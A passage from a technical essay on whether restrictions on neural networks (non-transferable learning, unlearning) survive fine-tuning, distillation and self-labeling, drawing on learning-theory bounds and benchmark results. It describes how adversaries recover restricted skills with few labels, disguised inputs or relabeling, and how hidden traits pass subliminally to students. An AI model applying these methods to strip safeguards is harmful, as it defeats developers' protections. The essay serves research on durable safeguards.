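The choice of domains may explain part of it. CIFAR and STL contain the same kinds of object, so the features a model needs to recognize ships in one would also help it recognize ships in the other. Deng and colleagues' source and target have mostly different classes, which probably makes it easier to degrade performance on the target while preserving it on the source. Another possible cause is that Hong and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy before any attack. This is a fair way to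 compare restricted models as released, but it ignores durability, which SOPHON achieves at the expense of other qualities. Hong and colleagues conclude that SOPHON needs very long training and may still not withstand fine-tuning that it didn't simulate.

The published tables also leave out a comparison with a network trained from scratch, which Deng and colleagues rightly include. Without such a network trained on the same tenth of the target data, we can't tell how much the restricted model helped the adversary. SOPHON's 72.9% is higher than the ordinary model's 65.7%, but the ordinary model wasn't trained on any target labels.

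A more recent attack modifies the inputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, raised accuracy on the restricted domain by up to 55.7%, using 1% of the authorized data and no access to the model's internals. Since the network didn't change, it must already have contained much of the information needed to classify the restricted images. For such models, even the static claim holds only for unmodified inputs.

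### Did divergence predict which methods lasted?

The statistical divergence between source and target, applied to the whole hypothesis class, can't explain why target accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 15.9% to 72.9% across the five models in NTLBench. All five have the same architecture and domains, and therefore the same d and λ*. Researchers often assume that divergence should predict transferability. Wang and colleagues, for example, write in their 2025 survey of transferability that domain adaptation theory lets us approximate transferability by this divergence.

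The divergence between source and target in each model's own features could explain the differences in durability, because training changes the features. NTLBench reports accuracy and doesn't measure this divergence, d, but the accuracies give a lower limit on d/2 + λ*. For the heads on any fixed representation, that sum must be at least the gap between target error and source error. The gap is 0.740 for NTL, 0.744 for CUTI-domain, 0.747 for CUPI-domain and 0.773 for H-NTL. These four gaps are almost identical, yet fine-tuning on target data brought the models' target accuracy to 37.8%, 15.9%, 58.4% and 53.3%. SOPHON's gap is only 0.447, and it recovered the most, which fits the idea that separation protects a model. But it also started with the highest target accuracy and so had less to recover. The true divergences could be higher than these limits suggest and might still correlate with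 durability, but the accuracies show no sign of this.

Of the five methods, only the original NTL trains on divergence. It resisted the purpose-built attack with source data best, at 44.3% when the others were at 60% or more. Against target data it came second to CUTI-domain, but its source accuracy also collapsed, so its training run may also have gone wrong. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, where training ran normally, the NTL model recovered as fully as an unrestricted model.

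This mixed pattern makes some sense given what each adversary needs. Someone with only source data can't train on the target directly, so they rely on improvements carrying over from the source. Less is likely to carry over if the features of the two domains are far apart, so a large MMD could help the developer. Someone with labeled target data doesn't need anything to carry over. They need the model to map target cats and target trucks to different features, however far both are from the source. MMD measures the distance between the domains, not the distance between classes within the target.

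On this account, divergence should offer some protection against attacks that train on source data and almost none against attacks that train on labeled target data. The evidence for protection against source data comes from one method, NTL, on one pair of datasets, and NTL differs from the other four methods in more than its MMD term. Testing this properly would require training many restricted models with one method, varying only the strength of the MMD term, and measuring the divergence of each model's features and how much training each attack needs.

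## Can learning theory bound how much data recovery takes?

The bounds so far cover either one fixed model or every model in a class, and neither kind suits an adversary who fine-tunes. Fine-tuning replaces the released model h₀, so a bound on the target error of h₀ no longer applies. A bound for the whole class still applies, but the error it guarantees is low because the class contains the ordinary model the developer started from. The developer needs a bound that covers only the models an adversary has the resources to reach.

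### The best model within a budget

Let R(h₀, B) again be the set of models that an adversary can make from h₀ at a cost of at most B. The developer needs to know

ε*(B) = min ε_T(h), over all h in R(h₀, B).

ε*(B) can only fall as B grows, and the restriction lasts up to budget B if ε*(B) is at least c, the developer's threshold for a harmless model. Every successful attack gives an upper limit on ε*(B). For example, fine-tuning the H-NTL model in NTLBench gives a limit of 0.467.

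B could measure money, training steps or data. Learning theory is most useful when B measures data, so here B is n_T, the number of labeled target examples the adversary has.

A lower bound on ε*(B) runs into trouble immediately. For any single task, some algorithm reaches the lowest possible error with no data at all, because it ignores its training examples and outputs the right classifier. Nobody could write that algorithm without already knowing the answers, so we would like to exclude it. Learning theory does so by requiring one algorithm to handle a whole family of tasks, and judging it by its worst result:

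minimax error = min over algorithms, max over tasks in the family, of the average target error.

If this number is 0.3, every algorithm has an average error of at least 0.3 on some task in the family, but the developer's task might not be one of the hard ones.

### Upper bounds help the adversary

The 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues also covers a learner who trains on labeled examples from both domains. The learner gives weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, then picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The bound on that classifier's target error is the sum of the lowest target error in the class, a term for sampling error, and a penalty for the distance between the domains. The penalty is 2(1 − α)(d/2 + λ*), plus a correction for sample size.

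An adversary can set α = 1 and use only target data. The penalty then disappears, and the learned classifier's target error exceeds the best in the class by at most

4 · √[(2V log(2(n_T + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / n_T],

where V is the VC dimension and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Neither the divergence nor the released weights appear here. However far a developer pushes the two domains' features apart, someone who trains a network of the same kind on enough labeled target data will get as close as they like to the best possible target error. (This assumes they can find the classifier that fits their data best, which may take a lot of computation.)

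The bound is very loose. If V is 100, it takes about 5.2 million target labels to guarantee with 95% confidence that the error is within 0.10 of the best. But this is an upper bound on the labels needed, so fifty might be enough.

The same theorem can be used to estimate when source data stop being useful. Let A be the total distance, d/2 + λ* plus the correction. Once the learner has V/A² target labels, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, however much there is. Ben-David and colleagues put this point at about 3,130 labels for V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which roughly match their experiments on product reviews. If A rose to 1, the number of labels would drop to 1,601, so increasing the distance between domains makes source data less useful to an adversary.

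### Recovery without target labels

The best-known lower bounds are for learners that have labeled source examples but only unlabeled target examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither a small λ* nor a small d is enough on its own for such a learner to succeed, even under covariate shift, where an input has the same correct label in both domains. If only one of them is guaranteed to be small, then for every learner and every sample size there is a task on which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

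The proof uses two tasks that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose the inputs are closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. The hypotheses are thresholds, which barely distinguish the two sets, so d is close to 0. The target labels might be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no point belongs to both domains. The learner gets the same data in both cases, and whatever classifier it outputs, its errors on the two possible targets add up to 1, so its error on at least one of them is at least 1/2.

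This is a lower bound of the right form, and it holds against an adversary with unlimited computation but no target labels. A single labeled target point would be enough to identify which of the two tasks the learner faces, so the construction behind the theorem gives no guarantee against an adversary who has one.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, make the problem look easier and still get a severe bound. They let the learner know a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target. They also require every input to be at least half as common in the source as in the target, so the source covers the whole target domain. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the result as follows. If there are N possible inputs, no algorithm can reach target error ε with failure probability δ on all such tasks unless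 its labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples together number at least

√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N].

With a trillion possible inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 837,000 examples. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible black-and-white images of just 16 by 16 pixels, so for those the bound exceeds 10³⁸ examples. Redko and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a class that fits the target perfectly can't by itself limit how much data adaptation needs.

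A number like 10³⁸ is a sign that the family includes tasks unlike anything a developer would restrict. The learner knows something about the target labels but nothing about how the source labels are arranged, and the source labels may follow no pattern. If the learner instead knows a class of limited complexity that contains a perfect source classifier, it needs no target data. Ben-David notes that the target error is then at most the source error divided by the minimum ratio of source to target frequency. With a ratio of 1/2, a classifier that errs on 1% of source inputs errs on at most 2% of target inputs. Even in the hard case, most of the sample can be unlabeled target examples, and Ben-David and Urner show settings where the labeled part shrinks to the usual size for the class.

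Unlabeled data don't always help much. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, prove lower bounds for a learner who knows both input distributions exactly, which is equivalent to having unlimited unlabeled examples. They assume only that nearby inputs tend to have similar labels. Under this assumption, source labels hardly improve the best achievable convergence rate if part of the target lies outside the region the source covers. Photographs and drawings fit this description, yet ordinary classifiers trained on one kind of image often do fairly well on another. Networks generalize by learning features, which the theorem's assumption about nearby inputs doesn't capture.

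### What source data are worth in target labels

Adversaries who want a capability will usually have some labeled examples of it. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) bounds what such a learner can achieve with n_S labeled source examples and n_T labeled target examples. It measures the relation between the domains by how large a model's error on the target can be when its error on the source is small.

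The excess error of a classifier is its error minus the lowest error in the class. Write e_S(h) and e_T(h) for the excess errors in the two domains. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C and every h in the class,

C · e_S(h) ≥ e_T(h)^ρ.

With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a classifier within 0.0001 of the best on the source is also within 0.0001 of the best on the target. With ρ = 4, the same classifier might be as far as 0.1 from the best on the target, since 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. A learner can still learn the target task from source data, but it has to be extremely accurate on the source.

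This measure can disagree with d because it depends on ratios rather than differences. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the source and between 0 and 1 in the target, and the correct threshold is 1/2. Then d = 1, and the classical bound caps the target error of a perfect source classifier at 0.50. But any threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so ρ = 1 and source examples are nearly as good as target examples. Unlike symmetric distances such as MMD, the exponent can also differ by direction, because transfer may be easier from target to source than the reverse.

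The lower bound is for two labels, a VC dimension V of at least 9 and ρ of at least 1. For any algorithm, some pair of domains with exponent ρ gives it an excess target error above

c · min{ (V/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)), (V/n_T)^(1/(2 − β_T)) }

with probability at least about 2%. Here c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and β_S and β_T, which lie between 0 and 1, describe how noisy the labels are, with larger values meaning an easier task. Hanneke and Kpotufe also give an algorithm that matches this rate up to constants and logarithmic factors, provided that the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. The minimum means that an ideal learner can do about as well with the more informative of the two datasets as with both.

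Take V = 100, a million source examples, ρ = 4 and equal noise in the two domains. To find how many target labels would be worth as much as the source data, set the two terms equal. The noise exponents cancel, which leaves

n_T = V · (n_S/V)^(1/ρ) = 100 · (10,000)^(1/4) = 1,000.

So at ρ = 4, a million source examples are worth about 1,000 target labels, and another nine million would raise that only to about 1,780. A million source examples would be worth 10,000 labels at ρ = 2 and about 316 at ρ = 8. Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a simplified formula for the effective sample size that leaves out V. For a million source examples at ρ = 4, it would give 32 labels instead of 1,000, so the simplification matters whenever V is large.

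Suppose the ordinary and restricted classifiers both mislabel 5% of photographs, and no classifier in the class mislabels fewer. The restricted classifier then has an excess source error of 0 and an excess target error of at least 0.85. No finite C and ρ satisfy the definition, because the left side is 0 and the right side is positive. The transfer exponent is therefore infinite for any class that contains a perfectly restricted classifier. In the worst case, source data then don't help the adversary, who needs as many labeled target examples as they would without them.

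The minimax bound doesn't guarantee that recovery takes much data in practice. The ordinary classifier was trained only on photographs, yet it mislabels just 5% of drawings. The class also contains classifiers that do well on photographs and badly on drawings, but ordinary training doesn't find them. The bound has to allow for a learner that can't tell these from classifiers that do well on both. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and the source-only attacks in the previous section succeeded without any target labels.

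### A bound that allows for known weights

*Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting closer to that of someone who holds a trained model. It covers predicting numbers with linear models and with networks that have one hidden layer, where training changes only one of the two layers of weights. Inputs follow a normal distribution, and each label is the output of a model with the true weights, plus random noise of variance σ². The source and the target each have their own true weights, so the best source model may not be the best target model.

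The distance Δ is defined through those weights. In the linear case, Δ² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions on target inputs. If the family allows a large enough Δ, then even with unlimited source data the average squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least

σ²p / (256 · n_T),

where p is roughly the number of weights to learn. The network with a fixed first layer has the same bound, and the other network has one of the same form with different constants. If Δ is moderate, unlimited source data still can't reduce the excess to zero. Only when Δ is very small does a source example substitute for a fixed number of target examples.

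Unlimited source data would reveal the source weights exactly, so the bound for large Δ also covers an adversary who has those weights. This is an advantage over the earlier results, but the bound's constant is weak. With p = 10,000 and one number to predict, the theorem shows only that the adversary needs at least about 390 target labels before the excess error can fall to a tenth of the noise, while ordinary linear regression would need about 110,000.

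The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the learner has no reason to favor any of the p directions in which the target weights could differ from the source weights. An adversary with a restricted model often has more information. If the developer made it by changing a few identifiable weights in a model that could do both tasks, an adversary who learns which weights changed has only those few to estimate. The bound for that smaller problem has a p of perhaps 1 or 10.

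Language models sometimes behave as if p were small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures something close to ε*(B), where B is the number of parameters that training may change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. These models hadn't been deliberately restricted, so the result shows how few parameters fine-tuning can change and still bring out an ability, but it doesn't show how well a particular safeguard resists fine-tuning.

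### A hidden skill and an absent one

All of these lower bounds assume the adversary must learn the target task. But a restricted model may already contain the skill without using it. Suppose its weights store two functions for labeling drawings, the ordinary classifier's and a useless one, and a switch selects the useless one. The adversary then only has to find out which function is right.

For a list of K functions that includes a perfect one, a standard result says that the number of labeled examples needed to find a function with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no more than

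(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With two functions, 10% error and 95% confidence, this bound is ln(40)/0.1, or about 37 examples. The bound holds because a function with an error above 10% has less than a 0.9ⁿ chance of getting n random examples right. Since only one of the two functions could be wrong, 29 examples are enough. If the useless function is wrong 90% of the time, two examples are enough, because it gets both right only 1% of the time. An adversary therefore needs fewer examples to rule out the function responsible when the model fails more completely on the target.

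The cost rises slowly with the number of stored functions. For a thousand it is about 100 examples, and for a million about 170.

Under Hanneke and Kpotufe's rates, learning an absent skill to within an excess error of ε takes between V/ε and V/ε² target labels, depending on the noise and ignoring constants, where V is the VC dimension. For V = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is between 1,000 and 10,000 labels. If V is a million, it is at least ten million. Real networks usually learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, so these figures probably overstate how many labels natural tasks need. But the number still depends on how complex the skill is, unlike the number needed to choose between two stored functions.

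Two models with the same target error can therefore differ greatly in how much data they need to recover a restricted capability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the total loss that the final model would have on the same number of new examples. The result, in bits, is the excess description length (EDL), an estimate of how much the model learned that applies beyond its training data. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero, however much the model memorizes.

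One of their toy models concerns the choice among K stored rules. They argue that a single example can eliminate all uncertainty about which rule is correct, even though its label has only k possible values. A lucky example can do this, but it can't happen on average if K is larger than k. Their formal version assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels, which can both be true only if K = k. With ten labels, an example provides at most 3.32 bits on average, so finding one rule among a million equally likely ones takes at least six examples. When the label is a written answer, it has a huge number of possible values, so one example may well be enough.

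Another of their toy models describes a skill made of many separate pieces, each of which the learner must see at least once, because an example of one piece contains no information about the rest. If there are 100 equally common pieces, it takes about 519 random examples on average to see them all, and for 100,000 pieces it takes about 1.2 million. Removing dangerous material from a model's pretraining data is meant to leave the adversary needing examples of every piece.

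Experiments on language models support the distinction. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to compare training that brings out a skill the model already has with training that teaches a new one. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information for comparable performance, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of what the model could do. The pattern appeared across several model families and kinds of task, including arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

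The advantage can be much smaller for rote facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had finished learning the pairs it partly knew before fine-tuning, but it was still learning others through the twentieth.

A developer could use such measurements to find out whether a restriction has only hidden a skill. If a little training data brings the skill back, it was probably there all along. A high EDL is harder to interpret because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, EDL depends on the training algorithm. A high value may mean that the skill is absent or that the developer chose a poor way to bring it out.

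### When data are not the obstacle

A restriction can also be hard to undo for reasons that don't involve data. Suppose a developer hides the skill behind a secret 128-bit key, and each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys makes the network classify drawings quite differently. With ten possible labels, identifying the key for certain takes at least 39 examples. The formula for a list of K functions shows that 918 are enough for 10% error with 95% confidence.

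This restriction is weak when judged by how much data recovery takes, since almost anyone can label 918 drawings. But no computer could test 2¹²⁸ keys one by one, and that alone could make the restriction hold, as long as the adversary can't find a faster method, such as fine-tuning the network until it no longer needs the key.

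## Does the restriction survive distillation or relabeling?

Distillation and relabeling both use a restricted model's outputs, so an adversary may get around the restriction even if the model's weights are very hard to retrain. In distillation, the restricted model is the teacher that a student model imitates.

### What a student learns from a restricted teacher

Let h be the restricted picture classifier, which mislabels 5% of photographs and 90% of drawings, and let s be a student of the same architecture. The adversary can measure how often the two disagree on photographs, ε_S(s, h), without knowing any correct labels. Whenever the student mislabels a photograph, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree, so the student's source error is at most ε_S(s, h) + ε_S(h). The classical bound then gives

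ε_T(s) ≤ ε_S(s, h) + ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ*.

If they disagree on 2% of photographs, and d = 1.6 and λ* = 0.10 as before, the cap is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.97. The cap would again be the same for a student of the ordinary classifier.

A developer needs a lower bound, and the triangle inequality gives one:

ε_T(s) ≥ ε_T(h) − ε_T(s, h).

If the student also imitates the teacher's answers about drawings and disagrees with only 3% of them, its target error is at least 0.87, regardless of architecture or the distance between the domains. But an adversary who wants the target capability has no reason to copy the teacher's mistakes.

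Suppose the student copies only answers about photographs. The definition of d then limits its disagreement with the teacher on drawings to ε_S(s, h) + d/2, so

ε_T(s) ≥ ε_T(h) − ε_S(s, h) − d/2 = 0.90 − 0.02 − 0.80 = 0.08.

A stronger restriction can't raise this guarantee much, because it also requires a larger d. We saw earlier that d/2 is at least ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) − λ*. The guarantee therefore can't exceed ε_S(h) + λ*, which is 0.15 here.

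The bounds therefore allow for the first section's suggestion that a student with random starting weights that copies only answers about photographs may handle drawings about as well as an ordinary classifier. NTLBench, the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, doesn't test this because none of its 15 attacks trains a new model to imitate the restricted one.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a failure can pass through source outputs alone. They trained a base network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the base network and learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on 5,000 digit images. With convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion between trousers and sandals passed to the student. With a fully connected network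 of four hidden units, the student's confusion rate was about 41% of the teacher's, and wider networks passed on less. Simulated quantum networks passed on about 95%. The classical results show that the failure mostly does not transfer, but they don't show that a fresh student would acquire the skill, because this student already knew the clothing labels.

An adversary with no real images can train a student on synthetic ones, but a restricted teacher causes more problems in this case. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that generate images on which student and teacher disagree. With an NTL teacher, the generated images drifted toward the target domain, where the teacher's outputs are deliberately different. The students learned the source task less well and copied the teacher's wrong answers on the target.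 Filtering out the target-like images reduced both problems. But Hong, Chen and colleagues measure target behavior by how often the student gives one designated wrong label, so a low score doesn't mean that the student gives the right one.

### When the developer distills

A developer can also distill a restricted model before releasing it, and would want the student to copy the failure. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether distillation makes the failure last in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained 100-million-parameter models on English and Korean text and tried to remove the Korean. They also trained 300-million-parameter models on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each task they trained an oracle, a model of the same architecture that never saw the unwanted material.

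In their first experiment, two students learned to imitate the oracle on the permitted and unwanted material. One started from the original model, which had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights. Both students' outputs ended up very close to the oracle's. Lee and colleagues then trained each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps at ten different learning rates, and judged it by the adversary's best result. The student that started from the original model quickly regained the skill, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

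As with the five models in NTLBench, d and λ* are the same for both students. Here the source and target errors are almost the same too, so no formula that uses only these four quantities can predict which student will recover quickly.

Developers usually have no oracle, so in the second experiment Lee and colleagues used imperfect teachers. They suppressed the unwanted skill with three existing unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. In the previous section's terms, the skill was hidden in the teachers but closer to absent in the students.

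The student's resistance to relearning depended on the teacher's quality. One arithmetic teacher had 80% accuracy on the permitted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another had 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less. *DUET* (2026), which also uses distillation for unlearning, found that a teacher damaged by aggressive unlearning produced a student that had lost general knowledge without reliably forgetting the unwanted material.

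Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing noise into a copy of the suppressed model's weights and distilling the suppressed model into that copy. More noise made the copy more resistant to relearning but required more training. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. A milder version slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. However, it lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little data, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

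### When student and teacher start from the same weights

A student can also acquire traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues biased a teacher toward one animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect did not occur between independently initialized models, and that Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about models that share their starting weights.

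Zhang and Chen restate the core of the theorem in a few lines. Let Δ be the change to the shared starting weights that produced the teacher. Let J be the matrix of how much each imitated output changes per unit change in each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

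Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the teacher's change affects the imitated outputs. If the teacher's change was a small step that lowered the loss on some task, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if the student's training data doesn't include that task.

For example, suppose that skill at drawings depends on one weight, a, and that the model's output on photographs is a + 2b. Restricting the model lowered a by 1 and left b alone, so the output on photographs fell by 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student matches this drop by lowering a by 0.2 and b by 0.4, though lowering b alone by 0.5 would also match it. The student therefore acquires a fifth of the restriction without seeing any drawings.

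Zhang and Chen estimate this fraction to be near zero for their convolutional networks, 0.11 for their narrow fully connected network and 0.73 for their quantum network. The actual transfer followed the same order, but it was larger than estimated for the fully connected and quantum networks.

### Why input divergence predicts little here

This calculation does not use any distance between photographs and drawings. However similar or different the images were, the student would acquire part of the restriction if outputs on both domains depended on the same weights, and none of it if they depended on entirely separate weights.

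In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. It also had extra outputs that received no training of their own, and the student learned only to match these extra outputs on images of random noise. When the student and teacher started from the same weights, the student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. With different starting weights, it got 9.52%, about the level of chance. The student also learned more from noise than from real digits, even though the real digits came from the test domain and so had no divergence from it.

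Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a teacher with a hidden preference for cats. Students trained on its answers to number prompts chose cats 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for gibberish prompts and 34.3% for medical questions. They suggest that unstructured inputs activate more of the network's features. This is plausible, though three kinds of prompt provide little evidence about which distance, if any, would predict the order.

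The theorem covers only the first step of training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the digit experiment through full training runs. Across 100 runs, the students averaged 55.28% accuracy. On 78% of steps, the update that matched the extra outputs also pointed toward better digit classification, but only very slightly (the average cosine similarity was 0.0075). Removing the part of each update that pointed that way reduced accuracy to 10.14%, while the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

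Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened when they changed the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of responses under the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Tang and colleagues found an effect from full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters, so model size or training settings may explain the conflict.

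Tang and colleagues also showed that transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

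Skills can pass in this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model learned to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. Training a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and its predictions explained 92% of their variance. After training on unrelated text, its student's predictions explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. This result required the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, and with only the sampled text, the student's predictions explained none of the variance.

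All of these teachers openly displayed the trait or skill, so the experiments don't show whether a suppressed skill would pass to a student. The theorem suggests that the answer depends on where the student starts. A student that starts from the teacher's weights from before the restriction should move toward the restriction, while one that starts from the weights from before the teacher learned the skill may move toward the skill. Outsiders rarely have either set of weights, but the developer has both. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start students from the teacher's weights because this improves the result. If the teacher has a hidden skill, such a student has it from the beginning. Lee and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to start from fresh weights instead.

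### Being wrong and knowing nothing

As the first section showed, a fixed rule can correct a model whose wrong answers reveal the right ones. In the extreme case, a ten-class model that always answers with the class after the correct one has 0% accuracy, and translating each answer back to the preceding class raises it to 100%. A model that knew nothing would be right about 10% of the time by chance, so a model that is always wrong must have information about the right answers.

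Accuracy of 10% doesn't prove that a classifier can't tell the classes apart either. Suppose it labels every drawn cat correctly but rotates the labels of the other nine classes. It gets 10% of drawings right, but a lookup table would correct all the other labels. If the adversary knows that each answer stands for a different class, they need about 19 labeled drawings on average to build the table, because they can infer the tenth entry once the other nine classes have appeared.

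A better test is the accuracy after the best possible translation,

A = sum over answers a of the largest Pr[h(x) = a and the correct label is y], over all labels y.

This is 100% for the classifier that rotates classes and 10% for one that always answers "cat." A developer with labeled target data can calculate it from the test that measures ordinary accuracy.

Methods of non-transferable learning train the model toward different outputs on the target, and Hong and colleagues list several. DSO uses wrong labels, such as the correct label plus one. SOPHON has two versions for classifiers. One inverts the label, so that every class except the correct one counts as right, and the other trains toward equal probabilities for all classes. The table shows what each choice would leave behind if a ten-class model learned it perfectly, with ties broken at random. It also includes a constant answer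 for comparison.

| Output on target inputs | Accuracy | Best accuracy from translating answers | Best accuracy from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label plus one | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All nine wrong labels equally | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| All ten labels equally | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same label every time | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Inverted labels are safe only if users can't see the probabilities. A single answer rules out just one class in ten, but the full list gives away the correct class because it is the only one with a probability of zero. Equal probabilities reveal nothing in either case, so they protect better against translation, even though they produce a higher measured accuracy.

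The original NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain maximize the loss on the correct label, which doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. A model that fully achieved this objective would never answer correctly. On CIFAR and STL, these models classified about 10 to 11% of target images correctly, which is more consistent with always giving the same answer. Hong, Chen and colleagues report that NTL models often assign the whole target domain to one class. Relabeling a constant answer doesn't recover the capability, but the network may still contain information that its answers don't show.

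### Labels that the model assigns itself

An adversary with target images but no labels can label the images with the restricted model, then train the model on those labels. This is a form of source-free domain adaptation, in which the learner has a trained model and unlabeled target data but no source data. NTLBench includes six such algorithms. The table gives their results on CIFAR and STL, where an ordinary model has 65.7% target accuracy.

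| Method | Target accuracy as released | Highest target accuracy after adaptation | Algorithms, out of six, that raised it by over five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 52.8% | 3 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 63.8% | 3 |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 42.1% | 3 |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 56.7% | 5 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 43.6% | 1 |

Without any target labels, the adversary raised the CUTI-domain model's target accuracy from 10.7% to 63.8%, almost matching the ordinary model. An algorithm can use unlabeled images to group similar drawings, but it can't learn from them that one group is called "cat." Unless it uses another trained model, it must get the link between groups and class names from the restricted model's weights. The initial target accuracy was therefore a poor measure of what the CUTI-domain model had retained.

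Half of the 30 combinations of method and algorithm gained five points or less. The CoWA algorithm never gained more than 2.5 points. Another, PLUE, gained at least 10 points on every model and produced the highest accuracy for NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain. AdaContrast and DIFO left the NTL and CUTI-domain models at 9 to 10% accuracy in both domains, which destroyed the permitted skill without recovering the restricted one.

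The upper bound on target error helps explain why results vary so much. Adaptation algorithms generally try to lower the part of the bound they can influence without target labels, by keeping source error low and bringing the two domains' features closer together. Source-free algorithms can't measure either quantity, so they start from a model that is already good on the source and fit the target to it. But λ* can rise as the features move together, as an earlier section showed.

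Mehra and colleagues combine their upper and lower bounds to show what adaptation can guarantee. Let L again be the rate at which the correct source and target rules disagree on the features, this time measured on target points, and let D be the total variation distance between the two sets of features. With the same improvement to the constant as before,

|ε_T(h) − L| ≤ ε_S(h) + D/2.

If ε_S = 0.05 and D/2 = 0.10, the target error is within 0.15 of L. It is at most 0.15 if the correct source and target labels always match (L = 0) and at least 0.85 if they always conflict (L = 1). An algorithm without target labels can make ε_S + D/2 small, but it can't measure L.

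In one of their examples, two representations achieve the same balance between source error and feature distance. One places each target cluster near the source cluster with the same label, and the other places it near a cluster with the wrong label. Whether adaptation succeeds depends on which solution training finds, and nothing in the unlabeled data favors either. The adversary could tell which had happened from a few labeled target examples. If the clusters were well separated but mislabeled, the adversary could then correct the labels with a lookup table.

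## Do safeguards in language models survive fine-tuning?

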